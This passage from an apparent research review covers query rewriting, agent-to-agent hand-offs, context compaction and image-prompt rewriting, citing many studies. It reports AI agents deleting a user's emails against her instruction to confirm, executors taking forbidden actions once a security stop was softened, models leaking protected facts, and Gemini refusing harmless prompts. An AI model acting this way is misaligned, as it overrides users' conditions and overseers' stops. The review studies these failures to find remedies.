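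Kotte explains the results through vocabulary. The FiQA questions already used the same words as the documents that answer them, so the rewriter mostly replaced good words with worse ones. The pandemic documents mostly say "COVID-19", while the queries used several names for the disease, so standard terms helped. These examples show individual queries on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change made by the rewriter | Test set | Score before | Score after |
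|---|---|---|---|
| "transfer" stock into a retirement account → "rollover" | FiQA | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "homework" on stocks → "independent research" | FiQA | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| "taking over payments" → the same, on e-commerce platforms | FiQA | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| "1099" tax form → "1099-NEC" | FiQA | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| "2019-nCOV" → "COVID-19" | TREC-COVID | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| "rapid testing" → "rapid diagnostic tests" | TREC-COVID | 0.21 | 0.54 |

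To measure the lost overlap, Kotte calculated the share of a query's distinct words that appear in the relevant documents. On FiQA, this share fell from 56.4 to 55.0 percent, a loss of about a seventh of a word in a ten-word query. On TREC-COVID it hardly changed, so overlap can't explain the improvement there. To look for another explanation, Kotte compared how common the old and new words were in the whole collection. In the typical improved query, the new words were 2.5 times as common as the ones they replaced. But the ratio was 2.0 for queries that got worse and 2.8 for queries that stayed the same, so it is a poor way to tell which queries improved.

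Another result counts against overlap as the main explanation. When Kotte told the rewriter to keep all technical terms and add no constraints, the share of FiQA queries that got worse fell from 35 to 24 percent, even though average overlap fell more than it had under the original instruction. The cautious instruction probably helped partly because it prevented changes in meaning, such as the move to e-commerce.

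Kotte recommends never rewriting queries in fields with stable terminology, and rewriting mainly where documents and users call the same thing by different names. Kotte also tried to decide for each query rather than for a whole collection of documents, using a simple statistical model to predict which rewrites would do harm. The model's predictions were only a little better than chance, even though it could use information about the relevant documents that a real search engine wouldn't have. The resulting policy did not reliably beat never rewriting. Perfect predictions would have raised the FiQA score only from 0.500 to 0.530.

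The rule applies only to complete, well-formed questions, because Kotte tested no other kind. It doesn't justify sending "Are they worth it in an old house?" to a search engine unchanged.

Models also often rewrite queries that are best left unchanged. When Ren and colleagues tested rewriters on such queries from WeChat, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 54 percent as they were, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained with an earlier method kept 4 percent.

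### How an average can hide the losers

The survey *Query expansion techniques for information retrieval* (2017) uses "Java" as an example of drift, because a search for it may shift toward programming when the top results are about the programming language. In an invented example, 100 people search for "java guide", of whom 80 want to learn the language and 20 are planning a trip to the Indonesian island.

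| Search | Programming pages in the top ten | Travel pages in the top ten | Average useful pages per person | People with at least one useful page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "java guide" | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 100 |
| "Java programming guide for beginners" | 9 | 0 | 7.2 | 80 |
| Both readings, merged | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 100 |

The programming rewrite raises the average from 4.4 to 7.2 but leaves the twenty travellers with no relevant results. A team that looked only at the average would choose it. If the test's builders had marked only programming pages as relevant, the travellers wouldn't count, and the rewrite would look even better.

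Abe and colleagues found something similar on TREC Web, a collection of web searches with several subtopics each. For the most ambiguous queries, adding keywords improved the first page of keyword search results, raising the ranking score from 44.1 to 55.4. But recall fell from 58.8 to 41.4, meaning the search found fewer of the relevant documents overall. The exact size of the ranking gain is uncertain because the researchers had to ignore documents that nobody had judged, which can inflate the scores of newer methods.

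### Why a retrieval score is indirect evidence

A retrieval score measures whether the search engine found documents that someone marked as relevant, so a rewrite can keep the user's meaning and still score poorly. In Kotte's example, "independent research" is a fair paraphrase of doing your "homework" on stocks, but the score fell from 1 to 0 because the relevant document used the word "homework". The 9 percent loss on FiQA therefore combines rewrites that changed the meaning with rewrites that kept it but didn't match the relevant documents' wording, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

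An unfaithful rewrite can also score well, because dozens of unsupported terms can have little effect on ranking quality. In *Tracing and Taming Hallucinated Terms via Subsequence-Association Filtering and Breadth-Aware Selection*, Jaiswal, Uprety and Tiwari (2026) counted the added terms that had no support in any document marked as relevant. Two rewriting methods, Query2doc and HyDE, added about 28 and 57 such terms to the average query. The researchers' own filtering method left fewer than five. Ranking quality was almost the same for all three methods across four test collections.

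Their count comes closer to measuring faithfulness, but it still compares the rewrite with documents, not the user's intent. "Programming" would have plenty of support in the documents about Java but would still be wrong for the travellers. This matters more when developers use retrieval scores as rewards in training, as Tu and colleagues do.

### Searching for several readings at once

If a system can't determine which interpretation of a query is right, it can search for more than one. It runs the original query and several rewrites separately, then merges the results. WeChat's system does part of this by running one rewrite alongside the original query.

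Systems usually merge the lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document 1/(60 + rank) points for every list it appears in and adds up the points. A page that ranks first for the original query and appears in no other list gets 1/61, or about 0.016 points. A page that ranks tenth for three rewrites gets 3/70, or about 0.043, so it places higher in the merged list. If the three rewrites share the same mistake, pages that match the mistake can therefore rank above the best result for the user's own words.

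*Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search* therefore gives the faithful query more weight than the alternatives. With triple weight, the first page in this example would get 0.049 points and come out ahead.

In *When More Reformulations Hurt*, Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to reword web queries. On one test collection, the first few rewordings improved recall, but further ones lowered it, and 50 rewordings gave worse results than the original query alone. In one case, a user wanted the list of ingredients in Supartz injections, but GPT-4o-mini changed the question to what the ingredients were for.

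ReformIR has a second model judge some of the documents the queries found, always against the original question. If documents from one rewording keep getting low marks, the system gives that rewording less weight and moves on to documents from the others. On one test collection, recall in the top 50 was 0.242 with the original query, 0.224 with five rewordings and 0.299 with five rewordings plus ReformIR.

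Judging pages against the user's original query keeps a search on topic, but it may not protect a less common meaning. If the query is "java guide", the model judging the pages has no more information about the user than the rewriter had, and it may also rank pages about programming higher. Five rewrites about programming don't help someone planning a trip to Java either, so at least one rewrite has to be about travel.

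Extra searches also take time and computing power. If each search returns 100 documents, the original query and five rewordings can return up to 600, so ReformIR judges only 50 or 100 of them. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025) reports large gains in accuracy from going from one query to three, but with diminishing returns. *LITTA* (2026) suggests about three queries in total as a compromise between coverage and resource use.

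Adding variety can make search results worse when a query has only one sensible reading. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) found that methods encouraging diverse results did better when the relevant documents differed from each other, but could do harm when they were alike. Someone who types "java guide" after an hour of questions about Python almost certainly wants the programming language, so pages about travel to Java would only take up space.

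## Briefing another agent: added assumptions and lost requirements

Unlike a search engine, an AI agent could notice that a request makes no sense. But if it has only the orchestrator's written brief, it often can't tell what the user asked for from what the orchestrator guessed.

Separate agents keep each context short, and they can work at the same time. If a user asks about five books, the agent looking up the fifth doesn't need the web pages about the first.

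### What delegation did to accuracy

Stojanovska and colleagues, whose study supplied the earlier example of a novel mistaken for a song, tested whether this pays off. They built four sets of questions, each asking for several unrelated facts, and made two versions of every set:

| Dataset | Each question asks for | Older facts from | Newer facts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Release years of five books | 2014–2019 | 2026 |
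| Nobel Prizes | Ages of the winners in one category and year | 2014–2019 | 2025–2026 |
| GDP | Growth rates of four countries | 2019 | 2025 |
| Products | Launch years of four award-winning products | 2021 | 2026 |

The four models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. The older facts predate every model's training cutoff, so a model might remember them, but it had to look up the newer ones.

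In the single-agent setup, one model searched the web itself. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to send each item to an executor, a fresh copy of the same model with the search tools. The orchestrator got back only the executor's final answer. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer from memory. The table gives average accuracy across models and datasets.

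| Setup | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did not lower the average score on older facts, but it lowered the score on newer facts by nine points, even though the executors had the same search tools as the single agent. The older facts are an easier test because a model that remembers half the answers can still score well despite some bad searches. Even so, the pattern suggests that delegation does the most harm when the orchestrator doesn't know the subject of its brief.

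GPT-5 was usually the best model when it worked alone, but it also lost the most accuracy when forced to delegate. Its accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.60 on new books and from 0.89 to 0.35 on new GDP figures.

### Assumptions the orchestrator adds

The researchers compared the user's question with the first brief about each book to see what had changed. GPT-5 named a medium, such as "book" or "novel", in up to 98 percent of its briefs about older books. This was an addition, because the question seems to have asked for the release year of "each of the following" and then listed titles without saying they were books.

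The next table shows how often the medium was right when a model named one.

| Model | Single agent, older books | Single agent, new books | Forced delegation, older books | Forced delegation, new books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 63% | 93% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 28% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | none named | 69% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

When GPT-5 could choose whether to delegate, its figure for new books was even lower, at 4 percent. It named authors much less often for new books than for older ones, which suggests it could partly detect which books were unfamiliar. But the authors it named for new books were all wrong.

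These errors can happen when a model's training data includes an older song or film but not a new novel with the same title. That is probably why GPT-5 mistook *The Night We Met* for a song.

GPT-5's mistake was writing its guess into the brief as a fact. The guess itself was understandable, since many people would also think of the song if they saw only the title.

Even an executor that finds the right answer may not use it. *The Calamity Club* is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, but GPT-5 asked the executor for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. Evidence of the novel appeared three times in the executor's search results. Because its task was to find a film, the executor guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as the final answer.

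A single agent makes the same kind of mistake. When GPT-5 searched for new books by itself, more than a third of the media it named were wrong. It still scored 0.91, probably because it could check its search results against the original question and try again when they didn't fit, which an agent given only a brief can't do.

An added instruction about where to look can also do damage. In one GDP task, the orchestrator told the executor to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visits. The executor didn't mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that hit the same block. Across all the datasets, single agents answered 73 percent of items correctly after a site refused them a page, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation. Some of GPT-5's large loss on GDP therefore did not come from mistaken identity, and the study doesn't divide the nine-point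 gap among its causes.

An orchestrator's wrong assumptions can also lead it to reject a correct answer. In one case, an executor correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator misremembered the year as 2022 and judged the answer wrong. Orchestrators disputed fewer than 1 percent of correct answers, but they more often sent the same task out again for no good reason.

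### How a stop becomes a caveat

A brief can also fail because a requirement no longer has its intended effect. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied fictional office tasks in which something should stop an action. In one task, a manager wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security team hasn't approved it.

In each test, a model with access to all the records identified the missing approval. A second call wrote the hand-off. Then an executor chose what to do after seeing the hand-off but not the full policy. In the vendor case, the hand-off mentioned the approval but described it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

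A check for missing topics would have passed this hand-off because it still mentions the approval, but the instruction to wait is gone. The researchers tried five ways of writing hand-offs that can drop this instruction, and compared them with hand-offs that stated it in full. The table gives one version of each.

| How the hand-off treats the missing approval | What happens to the stop | Stop lost or weakened | Executor chose the forbidden action |
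|---|---|---|---|
| States it in full (control) | It stays in force | 0% | 0% |
| Leaves it to the next agent | A named person's duty becomes an optional check | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortens it over several steps | Details vanish, or "must" becomes a remark | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Keeps repeating that the risk is low | The objection dissolves into apparent agreement | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Puts the plan first | Waiting becomes a small change to work already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
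| Cites a similar earlier case | An old approval stands in for the new one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Repeated shortening damaged the most hand-offs, but leaving the approval decision to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. Perhaps the next agent still hesitates when the record is garbled, but is more likely to go ahead when the record leaves the decision to it.

These percentages don't measure how often stops get lost in ordinary use. The researchers steered the hand-offs toward each kind of rewording, and they told the executor to treat the hand-off as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats. The zero in the control row for lost stops is also by design. The other zero is more useful because it means executors obeyed every stop that reached them intact.

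Over all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini weakened or lost the stop in 22.7 percent of cases and never chose the forbidden action. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning switched on weakened or lost the stop in 64.8 percent of cases and chose the forbidden action in 58.3 percent.

### Facts that arrive without their rules

Sometimes the requirement disappears altogether. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) had models check bank customers under a set of rules. In the hardest tasks, a fact had to pass through two hand-offs to reach the component that decided the case.

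A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model working alone found a relevant fact in 16 of these cases and lost none of them, since there were no hand-offs. When an orchestrator divided the work among sub-agents, the same model found such facts in 26 cases, but 22 of them were lost in the written messages. That left the decision-maker with 4 facts, compared with 16 when the model worked alone.

A lost fact can make the bank too lenient or too strict. In one task, the identity of a company's hidden owner was lost, so nobody checked that person against the sanctions list. In another, a customer had the same name as someone on a list of politically exposed people, but a different birth date and nationality. When those details were lost, the system escalated an innocent case.

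A stronger model, gpt-4.1-mini, lost only 1 of 18 facts in the orchestrator setup and 1 of 30 in a fixed three-stage pipeline. These counts are small, and the check looked for particular strings, so it may have counted some paraphrased facts as lost. Only 8 of 596 runs met the benchmark's full standard, so single agents almost always failed too. The study is decent evidence that facts get lost between agents, but it offers little guidance on which design a bank should choose.

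Rules about how to use a fact seem to be lost more easily than the fact itself. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent summarizes a conversation for another. The conversation might include an appointment with an immigration lawyer and a rule that the coordinator must not hear about it. A judge model then scored how well the summaries preserved the facts and the rules, with 1 meaning that every item was kept word for word.

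| Model | Rules, ordinary hand-off | Rules, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Under the 25-word limit, between 25 and 39 percent of the rules disappeared completely, while the facts the next agent needed almost never did. That limit is very tight, and raising it to 40 words helped. GPT-5-mini recovered to 0.92, though Qwen3-32B reached only 0.71.

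The researchers changed the label on the same rules from "context" to "instructions" to test whether models drop rules because they read them as background. The change made little difference, so the reason is still unclear.

A rule that survives the hand-off also has to be blunt to work reliably. In another test, the researchers kept the protected fact in the hand-off and varied only the wording of the rule. With no rule, GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in all 48 cases. It did so in 44 cases when told to "use discretion", 10 when told "please consider not disclosing" and 2 when told "do not disclose". A summarizer that softens "do not disclose" to "use discretion" therefore removes most of the rule's effect, much as in the office tasks.

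Requirements can also get lost in ordinary software work. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built AI agents for simulated business customers. In the researchers' own setup, an orchestrator interviewed the customer, and a coding sub-agent wrote the program from the orchestrator's instructions alone. In about 10 percent of builds, the exact names of the program's input and output fields were lost between the interview and the finished program. If the customer's system expects a field called "invoice_total" and the program returns "total", the result is useless even if the program reads invoices well.

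The true rate of hand-off loss must be higher, because this figure counts only missing field names, which are easy to detect because they are exact strings. The orchestrator sometimes also failed to pass on business rules, the customer's answers or the conditions of the test. The problem was worse in weaker models, and the strongest ones didn't have it.

### When an agent briefs itself

A long job involves hand-offs even with a single agent. When a session approaches the model's context limit, many systems replace the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The model then continues from a brief that it or another model wrote.

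In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that her AI agent had started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, with the condition "don't act until I tell you to."

Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them when it received a message such as "continue". In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the condition.

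The summary kept the condition in only 25 of the 100 sessions. By that count, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the condition (37 percent) and in 2 of the 25 sessions with it (8 percent). Losing the condition made a violation much more likely, but a test that looked only at deletions would have missed 47 of the 75 summaries that lost it.

In a larger test, the researchers inserted conditions of several kinds into long records of chats, tool use and research. Compaction preserved 17 percent of them on average. The test was hard because the researchers had joined many of the records from separate conversations, and a summarizer could reasonably take an early condition to be out of date. But no method kept more than 28.6 percent of 126 conditions that came from real software projects and applied to the task at hand.

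Users can help a little by saying which conditions are important. When a condition began with "This is an important constraint", gpt-oss-120b kept it in 22 percent of tool-use records instead of 9 percent. Placing the condition near the end of the conversation usually helped too, but neither method makes the summary reliable.

### Why the two failures need different remedies

Additions come mostly from the rewriter's own assumptions, while losses come from compression and pressure to proceed with the task. Giving the rewriter more space should therefore reduce losses, and the 40-word summaries support this, but it probably won't reduce additions. GPT-5 had all the space it needed when it briefed its executor about *The Calamity Club*, and it used some of it to describe a film the user hadn't asked about.

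Better models may not reduce added assumptions and lost requirements at the same pace. The stronger models in the bank and software studies lost very little. But GPT-5, the best single agent in Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, added details to its briefs more often than the other models did. The studies tested different models on different tasks, and none measured additions and losses in the same briefs, so the contrast is only suggestive.

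The two failures also need different checks. Someone can find added assumptions by reading the brief and asking whether the user said, or would accept, each detail. But they have to go through the original request to find lost requirements, checking that each one appears in the brief.

### What instructions to the agents repaired

The researchers tried several remedies, with mixed results:

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After | Source |
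|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell agents not to repeat a search | Repeated searches, GPT-5 | 4.4% | 6.6% | Stojanovska and colleagues |
| Tell executors to report pages they couldn't open | GDP accuracy under forced delegation, GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.44 | Stojanovska and colleagues |
| The same instruction | The same measure, gpt-oss-120b | 0.73 | 0.64 | Stojanovska and colleagues |
| Repeat the user's condition after compaction | Sessions with unapproved deletions | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 | Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
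| Tell the executor to check for authorization | Forbidden actions | 85.2% | 1.6% | Sun and colleagues |
| Put the full stop back into the hand-off | Forbidden actions | 85.2% | 0% | Sun and colleagues |

Telling the executor to check for authorization changes only what that executor does, though the results look almost as good as those from repairing the hand-off. The hand-offs were still defective in 95.3 percent of cases, so another agent that read them later without that instruction could make the original mistake. Restoring the full instruction to stop, with the missing approval, the person who can give it and a safe alternative, raised the share of executors that recognized the need to stop from 6.2 to 99.2 percent. In a related test, adding only an explicit stop label cut forbidden actions from 81.2 percent to zero, whereas stating only that approval was missing cut them to 73.4 percent.

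None of these studies tested an instruction against adding assumptions. Stojanovska and colleagues doubt that a flat ban would work, because some additions help. In one case, the orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which led the executor to the right book. A more promising brief might give the user's exact words and mark anything else as a guess, so that the executor could drop the guess if the evidence contradicted it.

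Asking the summarizer to preserve rules isn't enough for privacy either. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested prompts and formats of this kind, GPT-5-mini still revealed protected information in 58 of 288 cases. Adding a separate field listing who may see each fact led to no leaks in 48 cases, but the researchers had filled in that field from the correct answers. When they deliberately reversed its contents, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 cases, which is about as bad as having no rule.

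Wang, Zhang and colleagues had more success when they kept the user's conditions out of the summary. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting conditions into a list, which the system attaches to each summary. This preserved 90 to 95 percent of the conditions. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the share of answers that respected the condition rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Related designs remind each agent of the original request or use signed lists of requirements. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested signed lists against accidental loss and deliberate tampering in *Signed but Not Safe*.

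### Where delegation helped

Forced delegation sometimes helped in Stojanovska and colleagues' study. It improved Qwen3-30B's accuracy in six of eight comparisons, by as much as 25 points on new products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.68 to 0.73 on new GDP figures and from 0.73 to 0.89 on older products. Qwen was generally the weakest model when working alone, so it may have gained the most from handling one item at a time, but the study didn't establish the reason. The subject doesn't predict the result either. A country's name is hard to mistake for another, which might explain Claude's small gain on GDP, but GPT-5 had its worst losses on GDP.

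The bank study's results were also mixed. Dividing the work helped the Qwen model find more relevant facts, perhaps because the orchestrator asked more pointed questions, but gpt-4.1-mini found fewer facts that way than it did alone.

A short brief can protect a requirement better than the full conversation does. In one of Wang, Goyal and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini read the whole conversation, including the rule about what to keep private, and still used the forbidden details in 20 of 48 answers. When it received a hand-off that stated the rule explicitly, it used them in 2 of 48. A stronger model with the whole conversation used them in only 1 of 48, so the benefit of a good brief may depend on how easily the executor loses track of a long text.

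## Rewrites that lean in one direction

When GPT-5 mistook a new novel for an old song, the mistake depended on that particular title. Other changes recur across many requests because the added content has a stable source, which may be the provider's rules, the model's tendencies, or someone selling something.

Such changes don't average out. Suppose an opinion sits on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and a rewriter shifts each user's opinion by this amount:

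shift = b + e

Here b is the same for everyone, while e varies independently from user to user and averages zero. If e is typically about 0.3, its average over 10,000 users is typically about 0.3/√10,000, or 0.003. If b is 0.05, it stays at 0.05 however many users there are.

A user is very unlikely to notice a shift of 0.05 in a single message when random changes are as large as 0.3. A researcher can measure the shift by comparing thousands of rewrites. Random changes still harm the users they affect, but they don't move everyone's requests in the same direction.

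### Rules that providers set

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for the version of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 on its Azure cloud service, explains that a language model revised every prompt before the image model received it. In the page's example, a developer sends six words, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The rewrite has 86 words and adds a setting sun, the Space Needle, green parks, Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Few people would object to the Space Needle, but the setting sun would be wrong for someone who wanted a grey morning.

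Microsoft says it rewrites prompts for quality, safety and diversity, and describes the process as "maintaining intent". These aims can conflict. The safety instructions steer prompts away from copyrighted characters and public figures, so a request for a famous cartoon mouse might reach the image model as a request for a different mouse.

The diversity rule could be very specific. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025), a study of alternative image tools, reproduces an allegedly leaked DALL-E instruction that required the rewriter to state every person's descent and gender and to maintain the prompt's original intent. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026), an article critical of such rules, describes a version that a researcher extracted in December 2023. That version gave the listed ancestries equal probability and had disappeared from the instructions a month later.

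Developers could see the rewritten prompt, as the image model received it, in a field called revised_prompt. The field arrived with the finished image, so developers could compare the rewrite with the original but couldn't approve it first. It also didn't include the reason for each change. Azure customers could neither customize the rewriting nor turn it off.

Some developers wanted that control. In a forum post titled *Disable GPT-Image-1 default prompt rewrite*, one asked OpenAI to add a "disable_prompt_rewrite" switch to a later image model. The developer accepted that rewriting might help with poor prompts but needed to decide exactly what the image model received.

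Popular AI describes an experiment that supports this request. In it, 1,891 participants wrote prompts to reproduce target images, and automatic rewriting cut DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 by 58 percent. The participants had to match an exact picture, so almost any addition could move the result away from it. Someone with only a vague idea might have welcomed the same additions. A later version of the research found that rewriting helps with some tasks and harms others.

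Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, and OpenAI did the same in May. Rewrites for newer models can be harder to inspect. According to OpenAI's technical reference *Images*, its GPT image models don't return revised_prompt through the interface it covers. Popular AI reports that another OpenAI interface, the Responses API, still revises image prompts automatically and does return the field. So a missing field doesn't show that the image model received the user's own words.

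*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who use these systems through a website usually don't see the rewrites. The researchers wanted to include xAI's image generator in their study but had to leave it out because developers could no longer get its rewrites.

### The Gemini episode

In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to create images of people, about three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

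Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. But he said that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

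Raghavan identified two failures. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases that clearly shouldn't show one. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

He wrote of "tuning" and did not mention prompt rewriting, so the episode can't show that a rewriter caused the images. It does show that a rule that suits one request can give wrong results for another. The prompt "football players" leaves the players' appearance open, while "a German soldier in 1943" mostly determines the soldier's appearance without naming an ethnicity. A rewriter that checks only whether the user named an ethnicity would treat the two prompts alike.

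### The case for diversity rules, and the objections

An image generator can't leave a person's appearance blank. If neither the user nor a rule specifies it, it comes from the model's defaults, which can also lean in one direction. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt "a cab driver" became a description of an experienced man with a weathered face. Removing the diversity rule would therefore not make the rewriter neutral.

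There is also evidence that such rules can work as intended. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), language models successfully rewrote prompts to make the resulting images more diverse. When prompts were short and open, users mostly got a better choice of interpretations and the images rarely stopped fitting the request, but when prompts were detailed, the images often no longer matched what the user had asked for.

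The objections are strongest when the user has made a choice or wants to leave one open. Popular AI recounts a developer's complaint about a prompt in which a child named Kate makes pizza with friends. The rewrite gave the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could stay unspecified. Another user drawing a storyboard found that characters' ethnicity changed from one image to the next.

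Someone also has to decide which population the images should resemble. Showing a handful of ancestries in equal shares doesn't reflect any particular country or profession. A worldwide average would look odd in a brochure for a village clinic in Japan, and Japan's demographics wouldn't suit images meant for most other places.

Part of the disagreement arises because a diversity rule is meant to produce a fair mix over many images, while faithfulness concerns one user's request. A rewriter's prompts could produce a balanced mix across a million images of doctors and still give a particular user the wrong image.

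*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes letting the user choose which demographic proportions the images follow. For the prompt "a doctor", the user can ask for US or worldwide proportions. The rewriter then writes a separate prompt for each group, in matching proportions, and records the original prompt, the percentages and their sources. For "a happy person", which has no known population statistics, it is supposed to return no demographic data. This works best for people who want a set of images. Someone who wants one picture of a doctor still has to pick a group or accept one chosen at random.

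### Details the model adds by habit

A rule may tell the rewriting model to add detail, but the model chooses most of the details itself. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined DALL-E 3's rewrites of prompts about people from different countries. DALL-E 3 added the word "traditional" in 88 percent of its rewrites about cooking, even though most people in any country cook dinner in ordinary clothes in an ordinary kitchen.

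Urman and colleagues studied this tendency on a larger scale. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday scenes, such as "a living room", and sent them to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They then sent versions that named a place and were written in a language spoken there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. These versions covered 31 combinations of place and language.

To measure how much naming a place changed the rewrite, they turned both rewrites into lists of numbers, as dense retrieval does, and calculated:

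markedness = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

A score of 0 means the two rewrites have the same representation. The United States scored lowest, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, scored as high as 0.47. So the rewriters' unstated default was closest to an American scene.

A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a Finnish living room may well differ from an American one. Language may also explain part of the gap, because the American and British prompts were in English, and so were the versions that named no place.

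The words that rewrites add are better evidence of a lean. Rewrites added snow, pine and birch to Finnish scenes, even when the prompt was about advertising or politics. They added pyramids and sphinxes to Egyptian scenes, and sombreros and cactuses to Mexican ones. For Swiss and Nordic places, 77 to 96 percent of rewrites contained at least one of the ten added words most typical of that place.

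The image model might have drawn these clichés even without the rewrites. To find out, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewrites to two image models that have no rewriter. They used English prompts for four countries. Another model described the images, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

Only the rewritten prompts typically produced kangaroos and the outback for Australia, and pubs and cobblestones for Britain. The same image model drew from both the original and rewritten prompts, so the rewrite must have made the difference. India was a partial exception because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, though the rewrites added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

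A smaller test on Switzerland gave similar results, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison for the other places. They also did not define what a good picture of Finland should contain. A user who wants a winter postcard may like the snow, but a user who wants an office in Helsinki may get snow too.

Models also tend to rewrite prompts so that the images make sense. *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly draws an image, criticizes it and rewrites the prompt. When a user entered a fantastical prompt, the model sometimes flagged it as illogical and proposed a "fix" that departed from what the user wanted. One of the paper's test prompts asks for square red apples on a tree with circular leaves. Changing the apples to round ones would make the image more realistic but defeat the point of the request.

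Repeated rewriting makes this worse, because each version builds on the last. MAESTRO therefore turns the user's first prompt into a list of yes-or-no questions and checks every rewrite against them. This should catch changes like the round apples, but a model writes the questions and can add assumptions to them too. For a prompt asking for a "studio close-up shot" of an antique book, one question was whether the background was uncluttered, which the user had not mentioned.

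### Opinions that change in the rewriting

The best measurements of how AI rewrites change the opinions a person expressed come from text written for people, such as essays and social media posts. In the three studies below, no second model acted on the rewrite, so the studies can show how models alter a person's position, but not how often an AI agent would then do the wrong thing.

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) passed opinions through two calls to the same model. The first call received a debate topic, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five positions from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and wrote a short argument for that position. The second call received only the topic and the argument, and judged which of the five positions the argument expressed.

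The researchers repeated this 100 times for each position on 112 topics. They then averaged how often the second call recovered the original position. Random guessing would score 0.2, and none of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard prompts. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.686, and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 0.593.

| Position given to the first call | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
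| Agree strongly | 99.6% | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | 80.0% | 67.5% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 16.8% | 64.2% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | 90.3% | 51.5% |

GPT-5.4 rarely reversed an opinion, but about 82 percent of mild opinions came out as strong ones on the same side. Strong opinions came out as mild less than 1 percent of the time, so trouble judging strength doesn't seem enough to explain the shift. This lean towards stronger opinions need not favour either side of a debate. If equal numbers of people mildly agree and mildly disagree, making all their opinions strong leaves the average where it was but moves the two groups apart.

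A similar change could matter in an ordinary request. If a user writes "I'd rather take the train" and the rewriter turns this into "train only", the executor will not mention a much cheaper flight that the user would have wanted to hear about.

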